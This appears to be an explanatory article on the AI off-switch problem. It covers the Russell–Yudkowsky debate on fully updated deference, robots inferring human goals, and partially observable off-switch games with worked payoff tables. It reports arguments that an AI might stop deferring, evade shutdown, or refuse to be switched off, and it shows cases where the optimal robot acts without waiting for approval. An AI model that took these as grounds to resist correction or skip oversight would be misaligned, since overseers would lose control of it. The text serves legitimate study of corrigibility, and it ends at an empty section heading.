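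Designers can't easily keep an AI deferring by making it permanently uncertain about the goal. The AI has a reason to defer only if it believes that people's behaviour reflects the right goal, and in that case it can learn the goal by watching them.

The AI can stop deferring while it is still uncertain about its goal. The LessWrong post *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* argues that an agent's caution depends on how much it still expects to learn about its goal, not on how uncertain it is. The post also cites a theorem showing that this expected information gain falls to zero quite quickly.

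The numbers in the example are based on people having to manage without the AI after shutting it down. They might instead repair and restart it. If the AI expected the repaired version to achieve 95, it would accept shutdown. But it would expect that only if it believed its own reasoning would still fall short after accounting for everything it could learn, including that its programmers wanted to stop it.

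### Replies, and where the two sides differ

Stuart Russell answered the objection in an exchange with Yudkowsky published in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley. He points out that "do nothing, keep observing" is itself an action, so the off-switch game applies to it. Continuing to observe might use up scarce resources or block a railway line. Unless the AI is certain that people would allow this, it should tell them it plans to keep observing and let them stop it. This follows from the theorem if people never err, but an AI that expects them to stop it by mistake may still prefer to evade them.

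The paperclip example in Alexander's post describes an AI that is certain people want the universe filled with paperclips and is unsure only of the colour. Russell also objects that this example needs a prior that gives every other goal zero probability. He argues that an AI with a broad prior would gradually converge on what people want, asking permission and acting cautiously in the meantime. If the prior left out people's true preferences but included something 0.1% different, he argues, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible value, probably much more than they could achieve unaided.

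Yudkowsky replies that the AI stops investigating when gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, even if it is still uncertain. He expects that, under any learning rule anyone can currently state, the AI's average estimate of human values will by then be so wrong that maximising it would destroy everything people care about. He grants that a perfect rule would produce an AI that could safely run things. But even that AI would not let anyone shut it down or correct it, so if the programmers had left out one necessary line of code, they could not add it later.

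Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, accepts that an ideal assistant might refuse to be switched off and doesn't think this is a problem. Parents whose angry toddler wishes them dead do not serve the toddler's interests by killing themselves. Likewise, people may want an assistant that overrides a mistaken order.

Shah also expects such an assistant to learn very thoroughly before settling on a goal. With billions of years to act, it could reasonably spend a thousand years learning a single fact about people's preferences if doing so had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of the result. But he applies all this only to an assistant with a correct model of how behaviour reflects preferences, and he says nobody knows how to specify such a model.

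*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) gives a reason for deferring that does not depend on what the AI still has to learn. It argues that an AI that cares about human preferences will probably care whether it has tried to evade an order that expresses them. This argument would not help with an AI that cares little about the human's preferences or has badly misunderstood them.

Alexander suggests that the disagreement between Russell and Yudkowsky depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. If that couldn't happen, the loss of deference matters little, because the AI would stop deferring only after it had learned what people want. Otherwise, people would be unable to use the off switch in just the cases where they need it.

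How much this matters depends partly on how accurate the model has to be. Shah accepts that the margin for error may be narrow, since a slightly wrong model of behaviour could lead to a slightly wrong goal, and pursuing even that might be catastrophic. But he isn't sure it would be, because there is so much evidence that people don't want to be murdered that an AI with a modestly wrong model might still learn this. Yudkowsky expects much larger errors. The theorems about small games can't settle this, because they take the robot's model of the human as given.

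## How does the robot's way of interpreting human actions affect the human's control?

What a robot learns from a person's actions depends on how it explains them, so it can see everything she does and still learn too little. Suppose a robot doesn't know whether the lawn is off limits, and it sees its owner cross the garden on the paved path. If the lawn were off limits, she would always take the path. If she were allowed to walk on the lawn and both routes were equally quick, she would be equally likely to take either. A robot that started with even odds should now think there is a one-in-three chance that walking on the lawn is allowed.

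But suppose she knows the robot is watching and wants it to learn the rule. If walking on the lawn were allowed, she would do it to show the robot. So when the robot sees her on the path, it should conclude that the lawn is off limits.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) uses this example to distinguish two ways of interpreting the same behaviour. A literal robot assumes that the human acts only to get the task done, as if she were alone. A pragmatic robot assumes that she chooses her actions partly to inform it. A human who does choose her actions this way is called pedagogic.

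*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates et al., 2017) demonstrates the benefit of pragmatic interpretation in a simulated kitchen. The human wants soup, which contains no spinach, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. At one point she waits instead of adding spinach. A robot that interprets her actions literally fails to work out what she wants, but a pragmatic robot reasons that she would have added the spinach if she wanted salad, so it switches to soup.

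With four possible recipes and a slightly noisy human, the pragmatic robot and a pedagogic human cooked the right dish 97% of the time. A literal robot, paired with a human who ignored what the robot was learning, did so 46% of the time. With very noisy humans, the rates fell to 29% and 24%. The simulated humans behaved exactly as the robot assumed, so these results show what is possible when the human fits the robot's model.

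This kind of planning takes a lot of computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces the computation needed for exact solutions by an exponential factor. This made it possible to solve larger games, in which the human still taught and the robot still interpreted her actions as teaching.

### A limit on what a literal robot can learn

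Lazarski and Fernández Fisac calculate how much a literal robot can learn from one action. Suppose the human has one of two goals, and the robot gives probability b to her true goal and b′ to the rival. If she were working alone, k actions would be tied for best under the true goal and m under the rival. Every action that is best for the true goal is also best for the rival, so k is no larger than m.

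The literal robot assumes that she picks at random among the best actions. The action it sees therefore has probability 1/k under the true goal and 1/m under the rival. By Bayes' rule, the robot's new belief in the true goal is

(b/k) / (b/k + b′/m) = m·b / (m·b + k·b′).

This is below 1 as long as the robot gave the rival goal any chance at all. If k and m are equal, the new belief is the same as the old one and the robot has learned nothing. The human can't get past the limit by being more careful, because the formula already describes someone who never errs. (The published lemma attaches both k and m to the rival goal, but its proof uses them as here.)

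The limit can take away the human's control over the result. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's example, a human and a robot take turns building one of two four-block shapes, and they have already stacked one block on another. The wide shape needs two more blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The human places the third block and the robot places the fourth. Each correct block is worth 1 and each wrong block is worth −1.

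Suppose she wants the wide shape, but the robot gives it a probability of only 20%. If she puts her block on top, the robot concludes that she wants the tall shape and completes it. Putting her block at the side is the only good move for the wide shape but one of two good moves for the tall one. So if she does that, k is 1, m is 2, and the robot's belief in the wide shape rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or one third. The robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it puts the last block on top, and she gets the tall shape whichever move she makes.

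If the robot starts with belief b in the wide shape, a block at the side raises that belief to 2b/(1 + b), which is below one half whenever b is below one third. A literal robot that starts with more than two-thirds belief in the tall shape will therefore build the tall shape whatever the human does, even though it has seen every block she placed.

This is consistent with the earlier result that a robot learning from repeated orders always obeys a rational human, because an order names the action the robot should take. Here the human has to show what she wants through her own share of the work, and the same block can serve both goals.

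The example also leaves her few ways to object. She has no off switch, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac exclude odd moves such as placing a block far from the others. They expect that such moves would typically make a robot lose confidence and do nothing. The limit applies to one action at a time. If she faced the same choice repeatedly, each block she placed at the side would double the odds in favour of the wide shape. After seven, a robot that initially gave the wide shape a 1% probability would consider it the more likely one. Repetition would not help if k and m were equal.

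### Four levels of reasoning

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution is a robot that reasons through four levels. H0 is a human who works as if she were alone. R1 is a literal robot that assumes the human is H0. H2 is a human who predicts how R1 will respond to each of her possible actions and chooses accordingly. R3, the robot that actually acts, assumes the human is H2.

In this example, R1 again starts with 20% belief in the wide shape. R1 is noisy, so it usually makes the move it thinks best but sometimes makes the other one. At the noise level Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use in most of their plots, R1 follows a block at the side with another at the side 34% of the time, because it is only two-thirds sure of the tall shape. After a block on top, R1 is certain of the tall shape and makes the wrong move only 12% of the time.

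If H2 wants the tall shape, she therefore expects 1.76 from placing her block on top and 1.32 from placing it at the side. If she wants the wide shape, she expects −0.24 from the top and 0.68 from the side. Each placement is now best for only one goal. When R3 sees a block at the side, it concludes that she wants the wide shape and completes that shape.

This argument depends on R1's noise. If R1 always made the move it thought best, it would finish the tall shape after either placement, so H2 would have no reason to prefer one to the other.

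This reasoning gives the players a code in which the side means wide and the top means tall. Fisac and colleagues had pointed out that such codes need not be unique. For example, a blue button could mean "pick up the red object" if both players expected it to. If both players start from what the human would do when working alone, they can arrive at the same code without discussing it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compare the code to a Schelling focal point, a solution people settle on because it stands out, such as noon as a time to meet.

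Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this pair of policies is optimal for the whole game if the game is "action-separable", which has two requirements. First, for every goal, the actions that H2 ranks best must not be best for any other goal. Second, those actions must sacrifice no reward, so that the pair does as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start. The paperclip game described earlier fails the second requirement, because the human gave up two cents to show that she was nearly indifferent. If one action is best for several goals, the robot can only narrow down the possible goals, and they leave that case to future work.

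The experiment consists of calculations for the block-building game, with no human participants. It varies the robot's starting belief, b, and the human's reliability. As the human becomes more reliable, the literal robot's belief levels off at 2b/(1 + b), while the pragmatic robot's approaches certainty. If the starting belief is 1%, the literal robot's belief can never rise above 2%.

But the human may have to be extremely reliable. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac measure her reliability with a rationality parameter, which is the inverse of the noise parameter β used earlier, so a higher value means fewer errors. With R1 as noisy as in the example above, their formulas imply that a pragmatic robot starting at 20% comes to favour the wide shape after a block at the side only if her rationality parameter is above about 2.7. For a robot starting at 1%, the threshold is about 270. In that case,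 someone who wants the tall shape loses less than 0.02 by putting her block at the side, so a robot that allows for ordinary human error can infer very little from where she puts it. The published algorithm avoids this by treating her as perfectly rational, which makes the robot certain after a single action.

### When the human is not teaching

Such certainty is risky if the human doesn't know the code. If she wants the tall shape and acts as if she were alone, she will put her block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot will then build the wide shape. The table shows how often each pairing builds the right shape if 20% of people want the wide one, as the robot initially believes.

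| Robot | Human | If she wants the wide shape | If she wants the tall shape | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Pedagogic | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| Literal | Literal | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| Pragmatic | Literal | 100% | 50% | 60% |

Milli and Dragan prove that this order holds in every game with a shared payoff, although some pairings may tie. The proof compares neighbouring rows. The pragmatic robot is the best response to a pedagogic human, so a literal robot can't do better with her. The pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal robot as the literal human does, because she chooses her actions with that robot in mind. The literal robot is the best response to a literal human, so a pragmatic robot can't do better with her. So wrongly assuming the human is teaching is never better than wrongly assuming she isn't.

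When the designer is unsure about the human, the better robot to build depends on how many users know the code. In the table, the pragmatic robot does better on average if more than half of them do.

Milli and Dragan also tested both robots on data from an earlier experiment with 60 people. Each person crossed a grid to reach a goal worth 10 points. The tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, so there were eight possible sets of rules. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would see their route and that they would also earn the learner's points. The robots had to guess the rules from the routes.

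As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did worse with people who were not teaching than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. More surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot with people who were teaching, but the difference was not statistically significant.

One reason is that people differed in how they taught. The literal model described 89.7% of the non-teaching group better, but the pedagogic model described only 70.0% of the teaching group better. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pragmatic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so real people must have departed from the model in other ways too.

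A mixture of the two models predicted the teaching group's routes far better than either did alone, but it didn't help the pragmatic robot infer the rules. Milli and Dragan give a small example in which the model that predicts actions better is worse at inferring goals. In the example's data, one goal is twice as common as the other, but the robot assumes they are equally common. The worse predictor infers goals better because its error happens to cancel this mistake.

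Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what the human does, even if its model of her is inaccurate. They argue that this gives her more control over the outcome and counteracts the literal robot's overconfidence. The block-building example supports the claim about control. She always has a move that produces the shape she wants when the robot is pragmatic, but she has none if she wants the wide shape and the robot is literal and starts at 20%.

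However, Milli and Dragan measured how well the human and robot perform together, while the reply concerns which outcomes she could bring about if she knew how. Someone who doesn't know the code can't use that control, and in the table she does worse on average with the pragmatic robot. She might learn the code after seeing the robot misinterpret her once or twice, though neither paper tests whether people would. With the literal robot, she would have nothing to learn. Milli and Dragan suggest that simpler robots may turn out better if people find them easier to teach.

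A robot can also get clearer evidence without assuming that anyone is teaching it. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) have the robot steer towards situations in which people with different goals would do different things next. They tested this in a cooking task with up to 30 meals and in a game of hide-and-seek, in simulation and on real robots. The robot identified people's goals earlier and more accurately than the methods they compared it with. But it needs a list of the possible goals and of the ways people might pursue each one, and it assumes that nobody changes goal partway through. It also gets its information by influencing which choices the human faces.

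### Learning what each action means

A robot could instead learn from experience how to respond to each human action, without a theory of why the human chose it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a game of this kind with many rounds. In each round, the human has a private preference and chooses from a limited set of actions. The assistant sees her action but not her preference, and then chooses its own action. Both receive the same reward, which the assistant sees. This feedback helps the assistant considerably, and the block-building robot gets no comparable feedback.

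The robot sees only the human's action before it responds, so the number of actions available to her limits how many different needs it can meet. Suppose she has four needs, each requiring a different response, but can make only two gestures. If the robot has one fixed response to each gesture, it can meet at most two of the four needs, however well she and the robot coordinate.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare the players' total reward with that of the best fixed pair of policies chosen in hindsight. Their algorithms guarantee at least 1 − 1/e of that total, or about 63%, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds. If the players agree on a code beforehand, the shortfall grows only as the square root of T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, over 10,000 rounds the shortfall averages 0.1 per round without a code and 0.01 with one, out of a maximum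 reward of 1 per round.

The human's algorithm computes a joint plan for both players, follows her part of it, and rarely changes it. For each of her actions, the assistant separately learns which response earns the most, while allowing for the possibility that the plan has changed. If they share a code, she can signal a change of plan with a prearranged sequence of actions and then specify the assistant's new policy. The assistant needs to know very little about the game, but the human needs to plan in an elaborate way that real people are unlikely to manage.

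No efficient algorithm can guarantee a share larger than 63% unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are the same, which most computer scientists doubt. The hard part is deciding which few responses to attach to the human's few actions. This is at least as hard as choosing a fixed number of sets to cover as many items as possible, a problem known to be hard even to approximate well.

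The guarantee lets preferences change from round to round, but the changes can't depend on what the players have done. If they could, the players might never do as well as the best fixed pair in hindsight. For example, with three preferences and two human actions, an adversary who knows the history of play can always pick a preference that the players will serve correctly at most half the time. The best fixed pair would have served the preference correctly in at least two thirds of the rounds, so the players score at least one sixth of a point less per round, however long they play. Real people don't choose their preferences to defeat an assistant, but its behaviour may change what they want, and the guarantee doesn't cover that either.

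Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open what happens when one preference lasts through a long task, or when the assistant has private information.

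## What changes when the human and the robot each see something the other does not?

If the robot also has private information, the best plan can be for it to act without waiting for the human, even when the human is rational and both have the same payoff. This can't happen in the original off-switch game, where the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. In Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' game, too, only the human has private information.

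Garber and colleagues drop this assumption in the partially observable off-switch game, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025. They argue that the assumption is least plausible for the systems that cause the most concern, because a powerful AI might have more sensors and faster computation than the people trying to switch it off. *The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability*, a thesis from the University of California, Berkeley, covers three difficulties that arise when people see only part of what is going on: the off-switch problem, assistants that interfere with what people see, and deceptive behaviour in systems trained on human feedback.

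### The rules of the game

The game starts with a state of the world drawn at random from a prior distribution. The state contains everything that affects the payoff, including the human's preferences. The human and the robot then each receive an observation. The state determines the joint distribution of the two observations, so they can be noisy, overlap, or leave out much of the state. The human knows her own preferences, so her observation always includes them.

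The moves are the same as in the original game, and waiting still carries no penalty. Both players receive u_a(S) if the action goes ahead in state S and u_o(S) if it doesn't. In the examples below, u_o is always 0.

The game is common knowledge, meaning that both players know the prior, the payoffs and how the observations arise, each knows that the other knows this, and so on. But neither sees the other's observation.

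Garber and colleagues show that the players can't raise the best expected payoff by randomising, so it is enough to compare policies that assign one fixed move to each observation.

### The file deletion game

Suppose the human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The robot obtains some code for the job. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0, and only the robot knows which it has. The payoffs from running the code are:

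| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Compatible code is worth more on version 2.0 because that version runs faster. Modern code crashes a computer running version 1.0, while legacy code on version 2.0 only fails to delete the files. Not running the code is worth 0.

If the robot always waits, the human has to decide without knowing which code the robot has. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she switches the robot off. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on average, so she lets the robot proceed. The code therefore runs only on version 2.0, and the expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

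Now suppose the robot runs legacy code immediately and waits only when it has modern code, while the human keeps the same policy. Legacy code runs on both versions, for payoffs of 3 and −1. Modern code runs only on version 2.0, for a payoff of 5. The expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

With legacy code, the robot does better to run the code without waiting for the human, because her decision would be wrong on both versions. She would stop the code on version 1.0, where it is worth 3, and allow it on version 2.0, where it is worth −1. Waiting would therefore be worth −1/2 on average, while running the code at once is worth 1. With modern code, her decision is right on both versions, so waiting is worth 2.5 on average, compared with 0 for running it at once.

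The human is still rational. She switches the robot off on version 1.0 because the code might cause a crash, and that is the best decision she can make without seeing the code. But the robot can see that legacy code won't cause a crash, so waiting would block an expected benefit of 1.5 and prevent no harm. The original theorem needed her decision to match the true sign of U, and she lacks the information to ensure that. From the robot's point of view, she behaves like the error-prone humans discussed earlier.

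The robot and the human share a payoff, and running legacy code at once raises its expected value, so the robot serves both of them better by acting than by waiting.

To check that no other plan does better, take each of the human's four possible policies and find the robot's best response:

| Human lets the code run on | Robot's best move with legacy code | Robot's best move with modern code | Expected payoff |
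|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2.0 only | Run it | Wait | 7/4 |
| Version 1.0 only | Wait | Run it or switch off | 3/4 |
| Both versions | Run it or wait | Any move | 1/2 |
| Neither version | Run it | Any move | 1/2 |

The pair worth 7/4 is therefore the only optimal one. If one player could see both the version and the code, the expected payoff would be (3 + 5)/4 = 2. The optimal pair has a lower expected payoff because it runs legacy code on version 2.0.

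This method becomes impractical in larger games. The file deletion game has only 36 pairs of policies, but a game in which each player has ten possible observations has about 60 million. Garber and colleagues prove that finding an optimal pair is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works for every game. Finding the robot's best response to a known human policy is much easier.

Garber and colleagues also warn that the payoff in such a game may not represent everything the human cares about. She might object to a robot running code on her computer without permission, for example. If the designers stop the robot from doing this, it still does better to switch itself off when it has legacy code and wait when it has modern code than to always wait. Its expected payoff is then 5/4, so the restriction lowers the expected payoff by 1/2. The unrestricted robot runs code without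 permission half the time, so the restriction is worthwhile if each such run does the human more than 1 unit of harm that the payoffs leave out.

### What the human can learn from the robot's waiting

In the optimal pair, the robot waits only when it has modern code. A human who knows the robot's policy can therefore tell which code it has. Garber and colleagues describe such waiting as implicit communication.

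With the payoffs above, she would make the same decisions even if she ignored this clue. But if a crash had a payoff of −2 instead of −5, running unknown code on version 1.0 would have an average payoff of (3 − 2)/2 = 1/2. A human who ignores the clue would then let it run on both versions, and the best expected payoff would be 5/4. A human who realises that the robot waits only with modern code would stop it on version 1.0, and the expected payoff would again be 7/4.

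*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that is about to make a fast retrieval from a high shelf. The robot's sensors can detect whether a shelf bracket has partly collapsed, which the operator can't see from the floor. She knows how much she values speed and how much she minds accidents, but the robot doesn't. Neither can work out the payoff alone, because it depends on both the bracket's condition and her preferences. The retrieval is worth 430 to her on average if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is damaged.

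The operator thinks there is a 30% chance that the bracket is damaged, so her expected payoff from the retrieval is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. If the robot waits and she infers nothing from that, she will let it proceed. (Tong calls this move asking, but it counts as waiting here because the operator decides.) Waiting lowers the payoff by 100. A robot that expects her to approve anyway has no reason to accept that loss, so it goes ahead even when it knows the bracket is damaged.

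If both players understand that the robot waits only when the bracket is damaged, the operator will stop it. The robot isn't sure that she will want to, because it thinks there is a 50% chance that she would accept the retrieval even with a damaged bracket. Even so, this arrangement is worth 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 more on average than never waiting.

The failure depends partly on the robot's limited options. Tong's robot can go ahead or ask, but it can't cancel the retrieval on its own. If it could cancel by switching itself off, as in Garber and colleagues' game, it would do better to cancel than to go ahead with a damaged bracket, unless the more tolerant kind of operator valued that retrieval at more than 840.

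An operator who ignores the clue could also learn from accidents. If the bracket is damaged, each retrieval has a 90% chance of toppling the stack or dropping the item. Neither ever happens with a sound bracket, so after a single accident she would know that the bracket was damaged and would stop the robot if it waited.

### Redundant and private observations

In the file deletion game, each player knows something useful that the other doesn't. To identify when one player can safely make the whole decision, Garber and colleagues define redundant observations. A player's observations are redundant if they provide no information about the state beyond what the other player's observations already provide. For the robot, this means that

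P(S | O_H, O_A) = P(S | O_H),

where O_H is what the human observes and O_A is what the robot (the AI) observes. For the human's observations to be redundant, the right-hand side would have to be P(S | O_A).

Suppose the crate by the front door has a label describing its contents. The owner reads the label correctly, but the robot's camera misreads it 10% of the time, at random. She doesn't know what the robot read, but finding out would teach her nothing more about the crate, so the robot's observation is redundant.

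A player has no private observations if the other player can work out exactly what that player saw. Such a player always has redundant observations, but this condition is stricter than redundancy. The robot with the unreliable camera doesn't meet it, because the owner can't tell whether the robot misread the label. It would meet the condition if she could see its camera images on her phone.

In the file deletion game, neither player's observations are redundant. The human knows the version and the robot knows which code it has, but neither can infer anything from this about what the other knows.

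### Which player should make the decision?

Garber and colleagues prove that if the robot's observations are redundant, there is an optimal policy pair in which it always waits, and if the human's are redundant, there is one in which it never waits. Their proof starts with players who have no private observations, then uses a general theorem about adding noise to observations, though there is also a shorter proof.

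Imagine a referee who sees both players' observations and decides whether the action goes ahead. The referee calculates the expected gain from the action,

g(O_H, O_A) = E[u_a(S) − u_o(S) | O_H, O_A],

and lets it go ahead whenever g is positive. No pair of policies can do better than this, because the players' decisions can depend only on the same two observations.

If the robot's observations are redundant, adding O_A to O_H does not change the probability of any state, so it does not change g. The human can therefore calculate g from her own observation. If the robot always waits and she lets the action go ahead whenever g is positive, the pair makes the same decisions as the referee. No pair can do better than the referee, so this pair is optimal.

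If the human's observations are redundant, the robot can calculate g from its own observation. It acts when g is positive and switches itself off otherwise, so it never waits. This policy also matches the referee.

The proof doesn't require either player to know the full state, because the referee may not know it either. If the robot in the file deletion game can't tell which code it has, then nobody knows which code it is. The human still knows everything relevant that the robot knows, so always waiting is optimal. The table compares this case with others.

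| Human sees | Robot sees | An optimal policy for the robot | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Nothing | Always wait | 1 |
| Version and code | Code | Always wait | 2 |
| Version | Version and code | Never wait | 2 |
| Version | Code | Run legacy code, wait with modern code | 7/4 |

The theorem covers only cases in which one player's observations are redundant. When the human and the robot each see something the other does not, the robot does not always wait more if the human is better informed.

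By the theorem, an optimal pair of the given kind exists, but there may be others. For example, if both players see the version and the code, each player's observations are redundant, so the robot always waits in one optimal pair and never waits in another. Both pairs have an expected payoff of 2. The theorem shows only that the AI can always defer to a better-informed human without lowering the payoff. Garber and colleagues make a stronger claim in their introduction, that a rational AI always does defer to such a human.

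Because of this tie, a training process that rewards only the payoff could produce either kind of robot. A tiny penalty for waiting or a tiny chance of human error would break the tie, as it would for a robot certain of U. But there is no tie if the human sees both the version and the code and the robot sees only the code, because always waiting is then strictly better than any other policy.

The players' information can also vary from one occasion to the next. Garber and colleagues show that if an observation tells the robot exactly what the human saw, as when it happens to find the version number in a log file, some optimal pair of policies has the robot decide for itself on that occasion. If the human knows exactly what the robot saw, and the robot can tell that she knows, some optimal pair has it wait for her decision.

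### The original off-switch game as a special case

In the original game, the state is U, and the human observes it exactly. Any evidence about U that the robot received would therefore be redundant, and the theorem reduces to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' result for a rational human.

Her own observation is not redundant in that game unless the robot is already certain of U.

Garber and colleagues' theorem applies more widely because it doesn't require the human to know U. Suppose neither the crate's owner nor the robot knows whether the recycling point is open today. She might let the robot make a wasted trip, but it couldn't have prevented that by deciding for itself. Waiting can still be optimal as long as the robot knows nothing relevant that she doesn't.

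### What would make the human's observations redundant?

The human's observations are redundant only if the robot already knows everything relevant that she knows, including her preferences. Her preferences are part of the state, and she knows them exactly. If the robot thought two sets of preferences were possible, seeing her observation would settle which was right and so add information about the state. Her observations would therefore not be redundant to a robot that had far better sensors than any person but didn't know what she wanted.

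Even if the robot knew her preferences, it would also need to know the relevant facts she knows, such as that a neighbour is coming for the cables. A robot with only an imperfect signal of what she knows does not meet the condition, though it may still do better to act if the signal is good enough.

For any single decision, however, a weaker condition is enough. The proof needs only the sign of g, so the robot can safely decide for itself if nothing the human knows could change that sign. Suppose the owner values a clear hallway at either 8 or 12, and the robot doesn't know which. Her observation isn't redundant, because the robot could learn the right value from it. But removing the crate is worthwhile in both cases, so the robot doesn't need to consult her. The robot might still have to wait before deleting her files, if that would be a mistake under some of the preferences it considers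 possible.

The objection about fully updated deference concerns a robot that has learned everything its owner could tell it. In this game, her observations are then redundant, so the robot gains nothing by waiting for her. Waiting is still as good as acting if she knows everything relevant that the robot knows, she makes no mistakes, and the delay does no harm. The robot does strictly better by deciding for itself if it also knows something she doesn't know that would change her decision.

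## Does a better-informed human, or a less-informed robot, lead to more deference?

The robot can always wait for a human who knows everything relevant that the robot knows, and it never has to wait for one who knows nothing relevant beyond that. Between these extremes, giving the human more information or the robot less can make the robot wait less. Garber and colleagues show each effect in a separate small game in which the human is rational and the payoff is shared.

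Here, "waits less" means that the robot stops waiting on at least one of the observations where it used to wait and doesn't start waiting on any others.

### What counts as better information

The standard way to compare two observations is by garbling, which means adding noise or discarding detail. If garbling one observation can reproduce another, the first is at least as informative as the second. For example, a full version number is more informative than its first digit, because you can get the digit from the full number but not the full number from the digit.

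With two players, some kinds of noise have to be ruled out. Suppose the robot can take an action that is worth 2 if two tossed coins differ and −1 if they match. The human sees one coin and the robot sees the other. In one optimal pair of policies, the robot acts at once if its coin shows heads and waits if it shows tails, and the human approves the action if her coin shows heads. The action then goes ahead when the coins differ and when both show heads, so the expected payoff is (2 + 2 − 1)/4 = 3/4. To act on both mismatches and neither match, the robot would have to wait whether its coin showed heads or tails. The human would then have to approve the action whether hers showed heads or tails, which would let the matches through too.

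Now suppose that a machine scans both coins and shows the human only whether they differ, while the robot sees nothing. The display leaves out some information, since it doesn't reveal which coin shows heads. But the human can now approve exactly when the coins differ, which raises the expected payoff to (2 + 2)/4 = 1. The display helps her because it depends partly on the robot's coin, which she couldn't see before.

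To exclude cases like the coin machine, the definition allows only coordinated garbling, in which each player's noise may depend on that player's own observation and on a shared random event, but not on what the other player saw. For example, it allows a flickering hallway light that sometimes hides a crate's label from both the owner and the robot's camera.

With this restriction, a version of the classic theorem about the value of information holds for two players. *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests* (Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya, 2010) shows that one set of observations gives at least as high an optimal payoff as another, in every game with a shared payoff, if and only if the second set is a coordinated garbling of the first.

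The "if" half is easy to prove. Suppose the players' noisy observations are replaced with clean ones. Each player could add the old noise to the new observation and follow the old plan, and together they would earn as much as before. If the noise depended on a shared random event, they could agree in advance on the outcome of that event that is best for them and act as if it had happened. The best plan for the clean observations is therefore at least as good as the best plan for the noisy ones.

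Garber and colleagues apply both halves to off-switch games as a direct corollary, but the "only if" half needs a further argument. *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022) proves a similar theorem using games in which each player has as many possible actions as observations. In an off-switch game, the human has only two actions and the robot three, regardless of how many observations are possible. The examples below rely only on the "if" half.

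### When the human learns her full version number

In a variant of the file deletion game, the human's computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the robot has code of type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely. The robot sees the type of code but not the version. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

| Version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
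| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the human can see only the first digit of the version number. If it is 2, she lets the code run, since both types work. If it is 1, she stops it, because running it would have a negative average payoff: −3/4 if the robot waits with both types, −1/2 if it waits only with type A, and −1 if it waits only with type B.

For the robot, waiting is therefore worth 1 with either type, because the code runs on one version in three and is worth 3 there. Running it at once is worth 2/3 with type A and 1/3 with type B. The robot always waits, and the expected payoff is 1. (The appendix to the preprint gives 2/3 and swaps the human's two moves, but Garber and colleagues give the correct payoff in the published version.)

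Now suppose she can see the full version number. In the best plan, she lets the code run on 1.1 and 2.0 and stops it on 1.0. With type B, her choice is always right, and waiting is worth 2. With type A, she is wrong about both older versions: she blocks a gain of 1 on version 1.0 and allows a loss of 2 on version 1.1. Waiting is then worth only 1/3, compared with 2/3 for running the code at once. So the robot runs type A code immediately and waits only with type B. The expected payoff rises to 4/3, but the robot now waits only half the time.

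No other policy for the human does as well, even if the robot responds to it optimally. If she stopped the code on both 1.0 and 1.1, as she did before, the expected payoff would be 1. If she approved it only on 1.0 and 2.0, the payoff would be 5/6, and if she approved it on every version, it would be 1/2.

The human's extra knowledge leads her to make worse decisions for type A. When she could see only the first digit, she stopped the code on both older versions, giving up a payoff of 1 to avoid a loss of 2. Now she can treat the two versions differently, and her choices suit type B, where more is at stake.

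If a designer made the robot always wait, the human would make the same decisions, and the expected payoff would be (−2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 7/6. This is only 1/6 below the optimum and still better than when the human saw only one digit.

Extending the example in both directions shows that the robot's waiting can go up and down as she learns more:

| The human sees | In an optimal pair, the robot waits with | Expected payoff |
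|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Neither type | 1/2 |
| The first digit | Both types | 1 |
| The full version number | Type B only | 4/3 |
| The full version number and the type of code | Both types | 5/3 |

The payoff rises at every step, as the theorem requires. The top and bottom rows follow from the result about redundant observations. In the third row, surprisingly, a designer who gives the human some of the missing information may get less deference than before, even though giving her all of it would make it optimal for the robot to always defer.

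### When the robot loses sight of the number of bugs

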